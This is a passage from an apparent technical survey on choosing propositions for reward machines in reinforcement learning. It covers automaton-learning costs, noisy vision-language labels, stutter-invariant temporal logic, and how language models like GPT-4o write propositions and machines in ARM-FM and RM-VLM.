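possible transition functions. For four states, this is about 10^19 with three propositions and 10^77 with five. Some of these differ only in the names of the states, but for four states with a fixed initial state, removing the duplicates divides the total by no more than six. Knowing which labels can occur helps far more. With GeoGrid's seven labels, four states allow about 7 × 10^16 transition functions.

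Practical algorithms restrict the search by learning conditions instead of tables. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, use a program called ILASP, which looks for the smallest set of logical rules that fits the examples. Each rule either adds a transition or puts a condition on one. Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, work out how many rules there are to choose from. If a machine has |U| states, counting one for success and one for failure, and at most k transitions from any state to any other, there are

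(|U| − 2)(|U| − 1) · k

possible transitions, and 2p times as many possible conditions, because each transition can require any proposition to be true or false.

One of the office tasks is to visit the coffee machine and the mail room in either order and then the office, while avoiding decorations. Its smallest machine has six states. The full vocabulary has eight propositions, including four for locations A, B, C and D, which play no part in the task. With k = 1, this gives 20 possible transitions and 320 possible conditions. Dropping the four locations reduces the conditions to 160. The list of rules grows in proportion to the number of propositions but roughly with the square of the number of states. The search can grow much faster than the list because the algorithm must choose a combination of rules.

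Furelos-Blanco and Law's team describe restricting the vocabulary to relevant propositions as a great simplification, because ILASP then has fewer hypotheses to consider and does not have to discover which propositions matter. But their main office experiments keep all eight propositions, so the learning times can be compared only across tasks. ILASP took longer on average when the agent had to visit A, B, C and D in order than on the coffee and mail task, although both machines have six states. The researchers link the time to the number of subgoals, which is four in the first task and three in the second.

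Irrelevant propositions can also lengthen training. ILASP proposes its first machine once the agent has reached the goal, and revises it after each counterexample, as in Xu and colleagues' procedure. An early machine may contain an irrelevant proposition that happened to be true in the first successful episodes, and the agent follows that machine until a counterexample appears. The process always ends if the correct machine is among the finitely many candidates, because every counterexample eliminates at least one of them, but this guarantee is of little practical use when there are 10^77 candidates.

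The number of counterexamples needed can still be modest if the conditions are simple. Suppose four transitions each fire on a single proposition. A vocabulary of p propositions then gives p⁴ candidates, which is 625 for five propositions and 160,000 for 20. If each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining candidates, the larger vocabulary would require eight more counterexamples than the smaller one.

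Ardon and colleagues measured learning times on a grid with numbered, coloured checkpoints and a goal. They compared the method above with their own, which can also write conditions about "any" or "all" checkpoints of a colour. The times are for the last search, which found the correct machine, and ILASP had a limit of one hour:

| Task | Extra states without "any" and "all" | Time without | Time with |
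|---|---|---|---|
| visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 2 | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and avoid lava | 0 | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| visit any blue checkpoint, both yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | 2 | over an hour | 12.8 s |

Both methods received the same labels, so the table doesn't measure the cost of a larger vocabulary. If anything, the faster method had more conditions to choose from. Its gain appears where its machine has fewer states, which is consistent with the count of rules above. In the third task, the other method's machine also needed twice as many transitions.

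### Smaller machines with the same distinctions

*FORM* uses first-order reward machines, whose labels contain statements such as yellow(0) and blue(4), each of which names a checkpoint and its colour. A condition can refer to a particular checkpoint or use a quantifier. "∃X blue(X)" holds when the agent is on some blue checkpoint, and "∀X yellow(X)" holds once the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint since the machine entered its current state. For the task of visiting k yellow checkpoints and then the goal, an ordinary machine needs 2^k + 1 states, and a first-order machine needs three. The vocabulary still distinguishes every checkpoint, so a task can still refer specifically to checkpoint 7.

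The task still requires memory, however. To evaluate "all", the program keeps a buffer of the labels it has read since entering the current state. Ardon and colleagues also add one bit per yellow checkpoint to the agent's observation so that it knows which ones it has visited. With six yellow checkpoints, there are still 64 combinations, but ILASP doesn't have to construct a state for each. The combinations are instead part of the input to a neural network, which may treat similar ones alike.

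A first-order machine can also be reused in grids with more checkpoints. Ardon and colleagues learned one in a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six, where an ordinary machine would need 17 and 65 states. They had trained a separate policy for each machine state, so they could keep the policy for reaching the goal and retrain only the one for visiting the yellow checkpoints. This was much faster than training both from scratch. Retraining both policies from their earlier versions helped less, and with six checkpoints the gain was marginal. When a single policy covered the whole machine, it failed in the new grids.

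Hierarchies take advantage of repetition instead. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. A stack records where to continue when the called machine finishes. In the paper's CraftWorld environment, the task of making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather, in either order, and then requires a visit to one more location. The paper and leather machines each wait for two propositions in turn.

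A hierarchy saves no states for the book alone, since its three machines have 11 states in total and a single equivalent machine has nine. It saves states when larger tasks call the same machines repeatedly. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two propositions in order, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Ten levels of three states each make 30 states, but the equivalent single machine needs 1,025 states to track 1,024 steps. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy. They also report learning hierarchies for tasks where learning the single machine was not feasible.

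However, calls restrict how the agent can work. While the paper machine is running, finding the first material for leather has no effect, so the agent has to return for it later. Ardon and colleagues add that the method requires each task's level in advance, and that a hierarchy does not help with "any" and "all".

When subgoals are independent, Parac and Ardon use a simpler solution. They give each subgoal its own small machine and run them side by side. For six objects in any order, six two-state machines represent all 64 combinations. A language model then only has to write the small machines, which it did more reliably than it wrote single large ones.

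A large machine does not always need many policies. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* compares two ways of training. The first, Q-learning for reward machines, uses a policy for each machine state. After every step in the environment, the agent updates all of them, as if the machine had been in each state. More states therefore require more computation, but not necessarily more experience. The second uses a policy for each condition, such as "reach the coffee machine", wherever that condition appears. A machine with 64 states for six objects then needs only six policies, plus a rule for choosing among them in each state. Without shaping, the second approach learned faster on the office tasks, and it lost less of what it had learned when ILASP replaced the machine. But it does not generally find the optimal policy, because the agent pursues each subgoal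 without regard to what comes next.

The six policies would grow to many more if the vocabulary had hundreds of propositions, because the agent has to practise each one. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training policies to generalise across the symbols in temporal-logic instructions. An agent that has learned to reach some objects might then follow an instruction about another without separate training. This would reduce the training needed for a fine vocabulary, but not the size of the automaton. Parac and Ardon list the method among several that handle new formulas without further training but assume that every label is correct.

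### More propositions, more labelling errors

If a labelling function gets each of p propositions wrong on 2% of steps, independently of the others, the whole label is right with probability 0.98^p, which is 90% for five propositions and 67% for 20. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari et al., 2024) makes the same independence assumption when calculating the probability of a label from sensor readings.

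An incorrect label does no harm if the machine ignores the incorrect part. A machine state whose transitions depend only on "red" gets the wrong input on 2% of steps, however many other propositions there are. The 67% figure therefore overstates the harm from propositions that the task doesn't use.

Another problem with narrow propositions is that false alarms can outnumber true detections. If a sensor is right 98% of the time, whether or not its proposition is true, and the agent is equally likely to be on any of GeoGrid's 64 cells, then by Bayes' rule a report of "a red object" has a 61% chance of being correct, and a report of "the red triangle" has a 44% chance. Parac and Ardon's vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, had a mild version of this problem. It was right about circles on 99.4% of frames, but the agent was on a circle in only 4.3% of them, and 11.5% of the model's reports of a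 circle were wrong.

Accuracy also varied greatly from one proposition to another. For GeoGrid's five propositions, it was between 99.4% and 99.7%. These are the figures for a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube:

| Proposition | True on | Accuracy | Correct among "true" reports | Detected when true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
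| window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |
| cube in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |

Always answering "no" for "window fully open" would have been right on 63.9% of frames, more often than the model was. The prompt excluded partly open windows, which makes the proposition narrower and probably harder to detect. The researchers didn't test a broader wording. Based on these numbers, a designer can expect more trouble from one proposition that is hard to detect than from several that are easy.

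Every proposition also adds to the compute needed for labelling. The model labelled the data for one proposition at a time, and labelling the robot data for all five took about 70 hours of GPU time.

Wrong labels can also make an incorrect machine fit the data better than the correct one during learning. Parać and colleagues therefore let ILASP leave some traces unexplained. Each trace has a penalty that reflects how certain its labels are, and ILASP minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties of the traces they fail to fit. In an extended version of the work, they report that agents with machines learned this way performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones.

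### Propositions that expose errors

Extra propositions can also make labels more reliable, as GeoGrid's redundant colours and shapes do. In Parac and Ardon's example, the task is to reach a red object, and the model detects a true proposition with probability 0.9 and reports a false one with probability 0.05. If "red" were the only proposition, the agent would have a 37% chance of having reached a red object when the model reported "red". With all five propositions, that chance is only 6% when the model reports "red" without a shape, because the most likely explanation is an empty cell and one false alarm. The chance is 84% when the model reports both "red" and "circle".

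The researchers flipped propositions in GeoGrid's correct labels at random to compare three ways of tracking the machine state. One treats every label as correct, the second keeps a probability for each machine state but ignores how the propositions are related, and the third takes those relations into account. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs, and the share of episodes in which the first method lost track of the true machine state:

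| Task | Flip rate | Lost track | Labels treated as correct | Probabilities only | Probabilities and relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six objects, in colour order | 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| | 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| | 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| one object of each colour, avoiding triangles | 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| | 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
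| | 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The third column is roughly what one would expect if about 30 readings per episode could leave the machine in the wrong state in the first task, and about 22 in the second. For example, 1 − 0.98^30 is 45%. A longer task has more such readings, even with the same vocabulary.

On the longer task, keeping probabilities alone did worse than trusting every label, because the probability spread out over many machine states. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowledge about the labels, which includes both how often each label occurs and which ones are impossible. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge.

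The third method also needs an estimate of each proposition's error rate, which requires some correctly labelled data. On the longer task, assuming half the true rate did not reduce success. Assuming twice the true rate reduced success from 0.79 to 0.77 when the true rate was 2%, but from 0.52 to 0.00 when it was 5%.

Preconditions provide another check on labels. For the task of opening the drawer and the window, the reward depends only on whether they are open, so the coarsest reward-sufficient vocabulary omits the locks. Parac and Ardon include them and give the machine extra states for "unlocked". A locked drawer cannot open, so the tracker gives "drawer open" a probability of zero while the drawer is locked, whatever the model reports. The model reported a closed drawer as open on about a third of frames, so a machine that used these labels directly would soon advance by mistake. Even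 after the drawer is unlocked, the tracker assumes only a 0.5% chance that it opens at each step. A single report of "drawer open" raises this to about 1.4%, so it takes several reports to change the machine state.

With this method, agents opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of test episodes, the same as with perfect labels. Agents that treated labels as correct succeeded 59% of the time, and agents that used only probabilities succeeded 49% of the time. The reward machines in these two groups lacked the "unlocked" states, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the extra states and the better tracking.

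The improvement was smaller when the agent had to close the drawer and the window and then lock them. Success rose from 16% to 53%, compared with 97% for perfect labels. Knowing the state of the locks helps little in this task because an unlocked drawer may be open or closed, so the tracker has to rely on the two propositions that the model labels least accurately. But a different learning algorithm reached 92% with the same model's labels, so labelling errors alone don't explain the low success rate.

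## Lasting conditions, momentary events and the time step

A vocabulary also has a granularity in time. The labelling function produces one label per step, so the length of a step determines how many labels include a lasting condition and whether a brief event appears in the trace. A designer can change the step length without changing the propositions, for instance by running a robot at 50 steps a second instead of 10.

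### Two pickups

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 the second time it picks up a box, and can carry only one box at a time. This is one episode, labelled with a lasting condition and with an event:

| Step | The robot | "holds a box" | "just picked up a box" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches a box | false | false |
| 1 | picks it up | true | true |
| 2 | carries it | true | false |
| 3 | carries it | true | false |
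| 4 | puts it down | false | false |
| 5 | picks up another | true | true |
| 6 | carries it | true | false |

The obvious machine has three states and moves forward whenever its proposition is true. If the proposition is the event, the machine moves at steps 1 and 5, which is correct. If it is the lasting condition, the machine moves at steps 1 and 2 and gives the reward while the robot is still carrying the first box. Adding a fourth state that waits for empty hands fixes this, because the machine then moves at steps 1, 4 and 5.

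Now suppose the labelling function reads only every other step:

| Steps read | "holds a box", four-state machine | "just picked up a box", three-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | false, true, false, true: reward at step 6 | always false: no reward |
| 1, 3, 5 | always true: no reward | true, false, true: reward at step 5 |

Reading only the even steps misses both pickups, and reading only the odd steps misses step 4, the only step between the pickups when the robot's hands are empty. If the function reads every kth step from a random starting point, it catches a stretch of d steps with probability d/k, or with certainty if d is at least k. At k = 10, it misses nine out of ten one-step events on average. Even when a condition lasts long enough to be caught, two occurrences can look like one if the gap between them is shorter than k steps.

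### Repeated labels and the "next" operator

Linear temporal logic also has an operator ◯, "next". The formula ◯φ is true at a step if there is a following step and φ is true there. With it, a designer can write the two-pickup task as

◇(pickup ∧ ◯◇pickup),

which requires a pickup at some step and another at a later one. The version for the lasting condition doesn't need "next":

◇(hold ∧ ◇(¬hold ∧ ◇hold)).

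Repeating a label affects these formulas differently. The pickup formula is false on the trace "none, pickup, none" but true on "none, pickup, pickup, none", because the repeated label counts as a second pickup. The hold formula is false on "none, hold, none" and stays false however many times any of those labels is repeated.

Computer scientists call such repetition stuttering. *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance* (Merz, 2026) defines two traces as stuttering equivalent if they differ only by finite repetitions of their elements. The traces a, b, b, c and a, a, b, c are equivalent, but a, b, a, c is not equivalent to either. A formula is stutter-invariant if it has the same truth value on any two equivalent traces.

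Leslie Lamport introduced this property in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983) and argued that a specification logic must have it. He wanted a way to prove that a fine-grained program implements a coarser one. His *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (1993) illustrates the problem with a clock that shows hours and minutes. A clock that also shows seconds should count as a correct implementation. But without the seconds, its display reads 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24, which violates a specification that requires the minutes to change at every step. The "next" operator makes such specifications possible because it lets a formula count steps, so the formula's truth can depend on how finely the execution is divided.

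Lamport (2018), in *Stuttering Steps*, compares a trace to a video. A faster frame rate shows the same state in more frames, but the video should still satisfy the specification. He also requires every state the system reaches to appear in at least one frame. Reading every other step of the two-pickup episode violates this requirement for one of the propositions, whether the reading starts at the first step or the second.

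Any temporal-logic formula without "next" is stutter-invariant. Peled and Wilke proved the converse in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* (1997), showing that every stutter-invariant formula has an equivalent without "next". Their translation can make the formula exponentially longer, as *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000) points out, so a designer may have good reason to keep the operator.

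Păun and Chechik, in *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, show how to keep it safely. They define an event as a change in a lasting condition, so that "dropped" becomes hold ∧ ◯¬hold. At a fixed step, the truth of this formula depends on stuttering: it is true at the start of "hold, none" and false at the start of "hold, hold, none". But

◇(hold ∧ ◯¬hold)

is stutter-invariant, because the change occurs somewhere however long the robot holds the object. The equivalent formula without "next" is ◇(hold ∧ ◇¬hold). More generally, they prove that if A and B are stutter-invariant, so is ◇(¬A ∧ ◯A ∧ ◯B). A repeated label contains no change in A, so the formula passes over it.

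Applied to the two pickups, this gives

◇(¬hold ∧ ◯(hold ∧ ◇(¬hold ∧ ◯hold))),

which counts pickups correctly at any frame rate that misses no change. One trap remains. The formula for an event is true just before the change, so anything that should hold after the event needs a "next" of its own. In one of their examples, a robot that has deposited an object must not hold another until a sensor is on. Without the extra "next", the formula demands empty hands while the robot is still holding the first object.

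The operator can also be implicit in a proposition. For example, the formula for repeated labels in the discussion of automaton size used "last", which means there is no next step. Repeating the final label of any trace makes that formula true.

### A test for reward machines

Repeated labels cannot affect a reward machine if, for every state u it can reach and every label σ,

δ(δ(u, σ), σ) = δ(u, σ) and ρ(δ(u, σ), σ) = 0.

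Reading the same label a second time then leaves the machine in the same state and gives no reward. The four-state machine passes this test, but the three-state machine for two pickups fails it because two true labels in a row take it from its first state to its last.

The DoorKey machine also fails on a label that it normally never reads in u0. If the agent picks up the key and opens the door between two readings, the next label contains both facts. The machine moves to u1, and moves to u2 only when it reads the label again. The delay does little harm if the episode continues. But if the agent opens the door and reaches the goal between two readings, and the episode ends there, the machine stops at u2 and never gives its final reward of 1.0. The formula ◇(key ∧ ◇(door ∧ ◇goal)) avoids the problem because it allows all three conditions to hold at the same step. A designer could also avoid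 it by adding transitions that skip states and give the combined reward. Parac and Ardon instruct their language model not to write such transitions, so its machines also advance one transition at a time.

Machines that reward a condition for as long as it lasts violate the second equation. In DrawerWorld, the agent receives a reward on every step that it holds up the red box, so doubling the number of steps per second doubles the number of rewards.

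### Changing the control rate

Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often change the length of a step. Raising the control rate lengthens the runs of equal labels. Frame skip, where the environment repeats each action for several frames and returns only the last frame, shortens them. A stutter-invariant specification gives the same verdict in both cases as long as every run keeps at least one label. The documentation of Spot, a temporal-logic library, states the same condition for model checking, where merging steps is safe if it hides no change that the specification observes.

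The requirement also arises when a clock triggers a robot's controller, since the clock may tick many times before anything around the robot changes. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) therefore requires stutter-invariant assumptions about the environment. Its synthesis method doesn't support the operator "until", so some assumptions need "next". The designer has to write these so that repeating a state doesn't change whether they hold.

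Changing the time step may change the return even when the verdict stays the same. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and 10 steps a second, a reward that arrives after 10 seconds has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 50 steps a second, its weight is 0.99^500, less than 0.01. To keep the original weight, the designer would have to raise γ to about 0.998.

At a higher rate, the number of labels an event appears in depends on the labelling program. If the program compares each step with the one before, a pickup still appears in only one label. But if a camera updates the labels 10 times a second, the controller runs at 50 steps a second, and the program repeats the last label between updates, each pickup appears in five labels. The three-state machine then gives its reward after the first pickup.

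Frame skip causes the opposite problem, because it can skip the frame in which the pickup happens. A program can avoid this by combining the labels of all skipped frames, so that a proposition is true if it was true in any of them. But the combined label loses the order of events, and it can also lose which facts belong together. If the vocabulary has separate propositions for colours and kinds of object, picking up a red box and a blue ball within the same few frames gives the same label as picking up a red ball and a blue box. Using one proposition per object would distinguish these two cases but still wouldn't record the order.

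### Tasks that need exact timing

The main objection to giving up "next" is that some tasks depend on elapsed time. A robot may have to hold a button down for three seconds, or close a valve within five seconds of an alarm. If the propositions carry no timing information, a stutter-invariant formula cannot express either task, because its truth does not depend on how many steps in a row a label repeats.

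Counting steps is fragile because a machine built for one step rate measures the wrong duration at another. A machine that counts to three seconds needs about 30 states at 10 steps a second and about 150 at 50. Timed and metric temporal logics instead attach a duration to an operator, as in "eventually, within five seconds". A clock measures the duration, so a shorter time step doesn't move the deadline. This requires time stamps on the labels and clocks in the automaton.

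*How to approach modeling time?*, a help page for Lamport's specification language TLA+, describes a simpler approach that uses countdown timers. An upper-bound timer requires an action to happen before the timer reaches zero, while a lower-bound timer prevents the action until then. For a reward machine, the labelling function could run the timer and supply the proposition "the button has been down for three seconds". This is a lasting condition like any other, and the machine needs no extra states to count the time. But the agent may need to see the timer, because the environment state and machine state alone no longer determine when the reward will come.

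The "next" operator causes no problems when a step has a fixed meaning, as in a board game. A rule that the agent must leave a cell on its next move is clear as long as each label corresponds to one move.

### How RM-VLM labels conditions and events

Parac and Ardon's method, RM-VLM, handles both kinds of proposition. In OGBench-Scene, the robot-arm environment, all five propositions are lasting conditions, such as "the drawer is open". The vision-language model labelled every tenth frame, and the researchers interpolated the labels in between. This can misplace a change by up to nine frames and can miss a change that reverses within ten frames, though such quick reversals should be rare for a drawer or a lock.

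The same procedure would miss most pickups in MiniWorld-Pickup, so there the model saw every frame. For each of the six objects, the researchers asked the model at which frame the object disappears from the room, rather than whether the agent had just picked something up. They warned it that an object out of view has not disappeared, and then moved each answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames. Like Păun and Chechik, they derive the event from a change in a lasting condition. With every frame included, eight of the 5,000 episodes were too long for the model's input. To label new episodes, a small network compares two consecutive frames, but only when the agent takes the pickup action.

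The distinction also affects the machine's backward transitions. Under the instructions for writing machines, a lasting condition that can become false again should have a backward transition, so closing the drawer undoes progress towards opening it. The instructions prohibit backward transitions for momentary events.

Events can even make a machine smaller. Picking up all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green, takes only seven states plus one for failure, because each object vanishes when picked up, so the second red pickup must be the other red object. The matching GeoGrid task needs ten states because the agent can revisit the same object. But another instruction, to merge two consecutive transitions that have the same condition, would break the seven-state machine by letting it finish after one pickup of each colour. Merging makes sense for lasting conditions, where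 the second transition would fire on the next step anyway. The instructions avoid this error in the pickup task by also requiring the language model to name both the colour and the kind of object when it must track objects separately.

A language model also classifies each proposition as lasting or momentary, which helps the program that tracks the machine state under uncertain labels. For every machine state and lasting proposition, it answers two questions, and the answers set the probability that the proposition is true:

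| True when the machine enters the state? | Can one action change it? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 − ε |
| no | yes | ε |
| no | no | 0 |

A momentary proposition has probability ε in every state, where ε is 0.005 for OGBench-Scene and 0.116 for the other two environments. The larger value fits GeoGrid, where a colour and a shape have to occur together. Each pair is therefore (0.116/0.884)², or 1/58, times as likely as an empty label, which matches the grid's 58 empty cells for every cell with a particular object. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the same value implies a pickup on about 9% of steps, but the agent picks something up on only about 2.5%.

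The resulting probabilities matched an expert's in 119 of 120 runs, and the only failure was a response in the wrong format. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the environment descriptions given to the model already specified which facts last and which are momentary. For example, GeoGrid's description calls standing on an object momentary. If the agent could stay in its cell, that proposition would remain true for a second step, and a machine that counts visits by counting labels would count one visit twice.

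## How language models choose the propositions

When a language model writes a reward machine from a task description, it often has to come up with the propositions too. The prompt then determines much of their granularity, sometimes through seemingly unrelated details such as the output format.

### Working from a fixed list

In one early system, people still supplied the vocabulary. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write automata for a simulated car. They told the model that it was an expert in American traffic rules and asked for the steps for turning right at an intersection. It answered that the driver should get into the right-hand lane, signal, and check for traffic and pedestrians. In a second prompt, they had the model map each step onto a fixed list of propositions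 and actions, and in a third, they had it work out the states and transitions.

The propositions cover two intersections (J and b), a green light, a car on the left and a pedestrian on the right. Checking for traffic maps easily onto this list, but signalling and changing lanes don't because no proposition represents them. The automaton could therefore be no more fine-grained than the list, however detailed the advice was.

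The automaton filters label sequences and should accept every one that could earn a reward. The agent looks for the smallest reward machine that fits both the automaton and its own experience. If the automaton rejects a sequence that did earn a reward, the program adds that sequence to the prompt and asks for a new automaton, up to a fixed number of attempts.

In one case study, the car could take any route to intersection b, but the model's automaton required it to go through J first. A rewarded trip by another route contradicted this, so the revised automaton left J out. The feedback removed an unnecessary milestone, but it could not have added a useful one, because an automaton that requires too little never rejects a rewarded sequence. It also could not have fixed a coarse vocabulary, because the counterexample uses the same labels. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that the automata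 sped up learning by 30% in two case studies, with five runs each. They also describe a variant that needs no list of propositions, in which the model is given example automata with descriptions and writes one for the new task. Their experiments measure reward, not the quality of the propositions.

A language model can translate English into temporal logic without choosing the propositions. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) use sentences that contain placeholders such as "prop_1", and their prompt forbids any other proposition. They randomly generated 897 distinct formulas with up to ten propositions each and produced 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. A translation is correct if it is true of exactly the same traces as the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.7,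 translated 67.69% correctly, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, translated 44.54% correctly. Success fell as formulas became longer and nested more temporal operators, and it was most strongly associated with the size of the automaton.

In another test, the propositions stood for coloured regions on a map and the sentences read like instructions to a robot. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.37% of the sentences correctly, a drop of 19 percentage points. Bayat and colleagues explain that the model also had to connect words with propositions. But the set of formulas and the style of the sentences changed too, so the drop does not measure that difficulty alone. The model still did not have to decide which regions should have propositions.

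These results suggest that factorisation could help a translator by shortening formulas. With colour and shape propositions, GeoGrid's ban on triangles is □¬triangle, which has three symbols. With object propositions, the formula has seven symbols because each triangle needs its own proposition. Both formulas need the same number of automaton states, but a model will get the longer one wrong more often if length makes translation harder.

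Bayat and colleagues also include a check that could expose a coarse vocabulary. Fixed rules turn the model's formula back into English, and the user confirms the result before the program builds a controller. If the list had colours but no shapes, a request to visit the red circle might come back as "eventually the robot is on something red", and the user would see that the shape was missing.

### Two prompts

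ARM-FM and RM-VLM both let the model write the propositions, but with nearly opposite instructions.

For ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used GPT-4o on every task except a large set discussed below. The model receives a short description of the environment, the mission in one sentence and a list of requirements for the reward machine. The machine must make the reward denser, use as few states and transitions as possible and follow a strict format. Its events must be true-or-false conditions on the environment's state, never raw actions. Over several rounds, a critic model compares the machine with a checklist and either approves it or lists changes. With another pair of prompts, one model then writes a Python function for each event and another reviews the code.

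The propositions appear only as labels on the transitions the model writes, so a proposition exists only if some transition uses it. The implicit criterion is the smallest machine that still guides the agent, but the prompt doesn't define how much guidance is enough. For DoorKey, the smallest machine has two states and rewards only reaching the goal. GPT-4o's machine has four. Adding rewards for coming near the key and near the door would bring it to six and might guide the agent better still.

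The corridor example shows what is missing. With a corridor of n cells in k equal stretches, exploration takes n²/k steps on average. Suppose the designer is willing to pay c steps of exploration to save one machine state. The total cost is then

n²/k + ck,

which is smallest at k = n/√c. For 60 cells, this gives six stretches if c = 100 and three if c = 400. The ARM-FM prompt contains no such price, so the model has to strike the balance itself. The critic's checklist repeats both demands and adds a search for missing edge cases, unpunished failures and rewards that the agent could exploit.

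For RM-VLM, Parac and Ardon prompt the model for the propositions before any reward machine is built, covering all the tasks in an environment at once. Each proposition must describe something a task refers to directly, either an action or a state the agent must reach or avoid. The vocabulary must distinguish exactly the objects and attributes that the tasks distinguish, so that every subgoal and constraint can be written as a Boolean formula over the propositions. The prompt rules out preconditions, intermediate configurations, counts and pairs of propositions that negate each other.

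This is close to asking for the coarsest reward-sufficient vocabulary for a set of tasks, but based on the tasks' wording instead of their reward. The two can give different vocabularies. The GeoGrid task that forbids triangles mentions three colours and one shape, which separate all seven groups of steps, although its reward needs only five labels. The ban on counts suits a reward machine, which already keeps track of progress.

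Relying on the wording has a larger effect on milestones. The DoorKey mission text includes picking up the key, unlocking the door and getting to the goal, so Parac and Ardon's rules would allow propositions for all three. If the text were only "get to the green goal square", the rules would exclude the key and the door as preconditions. Craftium is such a task, since the agent's only objective is to mine a diamond. A model that followed the RM-VLM rules strictly would write a single proposition about the diamond. GPT-4o added wood, stone and iron without human help, apparently from knowledge of games like Minecraft, and agents without those milestones made almost no progress.

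By contrast, Parac and Ardon's next prompt, which turns the propositions into machines, calls for as many meaningful intermediate states as possible and a separate transition for every necessary precondition. ARM-FM calls for as few states as possible. But the machine can only use propositions already in the vocabulary.

In their robot-arm environment, the shared vocabulary resolves this conflict. The task "open both the drawer and the window" doesn't mention the locks, but another task requires the robot to re-engage them, so the vocabulary includes propositions for them. The machine for the opening task can then include the "unlocked" states that help catch false reports of an open drawer. If a designer ran the same prompts for the opening task alone, the rules would leave out the locks and the machine could not have those states.

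A shared vocabulary also reduces labelling, because the vision-language model labels a set of recorded episodes once and every task reuses the labels. If a new task needs a new proposition, the model has to go through the recordings again. ARM-FM's Python functions take very little compute to run, so it can use a separate vocabulary for each task. Its machines for related grid worlds use the name `has_key` in one place and `got_key` in another for the same condition. The agent can still transfer what it has learned between tasks, because its policy receives a numerical encoding of a description, and descriptions such as "pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar encodings.

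### The propositions GPT-4o wrote

Creus Castanyer and colleagues print six machines. The table compares the number of propositions in each with the number that would be enough to draw the same distinctions if transitions could use "and", "or" and "not":

| Machine | Propositions | Enough with Boolean conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 4 | 3 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 5 | 4 |
| UnlockToUnlock | 8 | 6 |
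| KeyCorridor | 4 | 3 |
| Craftium | 4 | 4 |
| Meta-World | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

The extra propositions come from the output format, which allows only one event name on each transition. A machine that must change state when the agent no longer holds the key therefore needs a separate proposition for not holding it. Judging by their names, seven of the 32 propositions for Meta-World are negations of others. RM-VLM's transitions carry Boolean formulas, so Parac and Ardon can forbid such pairs without limiting what the machine can express.

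The same restriction explains the compound propositions in KeyCorridor, `on_purple_door_and_not_has_key` and `on_purple_door_and_has_key`. Together with `got_key` and `opened_red_door`, they distinguish the same situations as three simpler propositions: the agent is in the purple doorway, it has a key, and the red door is open.

The compound propositions also limit the machine to one route. It leaves its initial state only when the agent stands in the purple doorway without a key, and it responds to the key only after that. This works if the key is behind the purple door. If the agent found the key somewhere else first, it would have to put the key down and visit the purple doorway before receiving any reward. The plain proposition "has a key" would have allowed another transition for that case.

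Single event names also leave some machines ambiguous. In Meta-World's initial state, `near_object` leads to one state with a reward of 0.2 and `grasp_success` to another with a reward of 0.4. A robot that has grasped an object is presumably also near it, so both propositions hold. The listing doesn't specify which transition applies then. Parac and Ardon's instructions require that no label satisfy the conditions of two transitions from the same state.

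A proposition's name can be more general than the code that computes it. In UnlockToUnlock, `entered_goal_room` is true when the agent's column number is below 5, which covers the leftmost five columns of the grid. GPT-4o described this as an "example check" in a code comment. In a layout with the goal room on the right, the proposition would be false when the agent reached the goal and could be true somewhere else. The functions for keys and doors are more robust because they check what the agent is carrying or search the whole grid for a door of the right colour.

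The room test may reflect what the code could access. The DoorKey prompt, which served as the template for the other tasks, gives the code access to the contents of each cell, the agent's position and direction, the object it carries and the grid size, but to nothing that identifies a room. A program could work out the rooms from the walls and doors, but comparing a column number is much easier. When code assigns the labels, the most convenient propositions are those the environment's API already supports.

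The room proposition also ends the machine early, because entering the goal room earns 0.3 and leads to the final state. If the ball is in that room, the agent has to enter before it can pick up the ball, so the machine never gives its largest reward, the 1 for picking up the ball. The agent still has a reason to finish the task because the environment gives its own reward.

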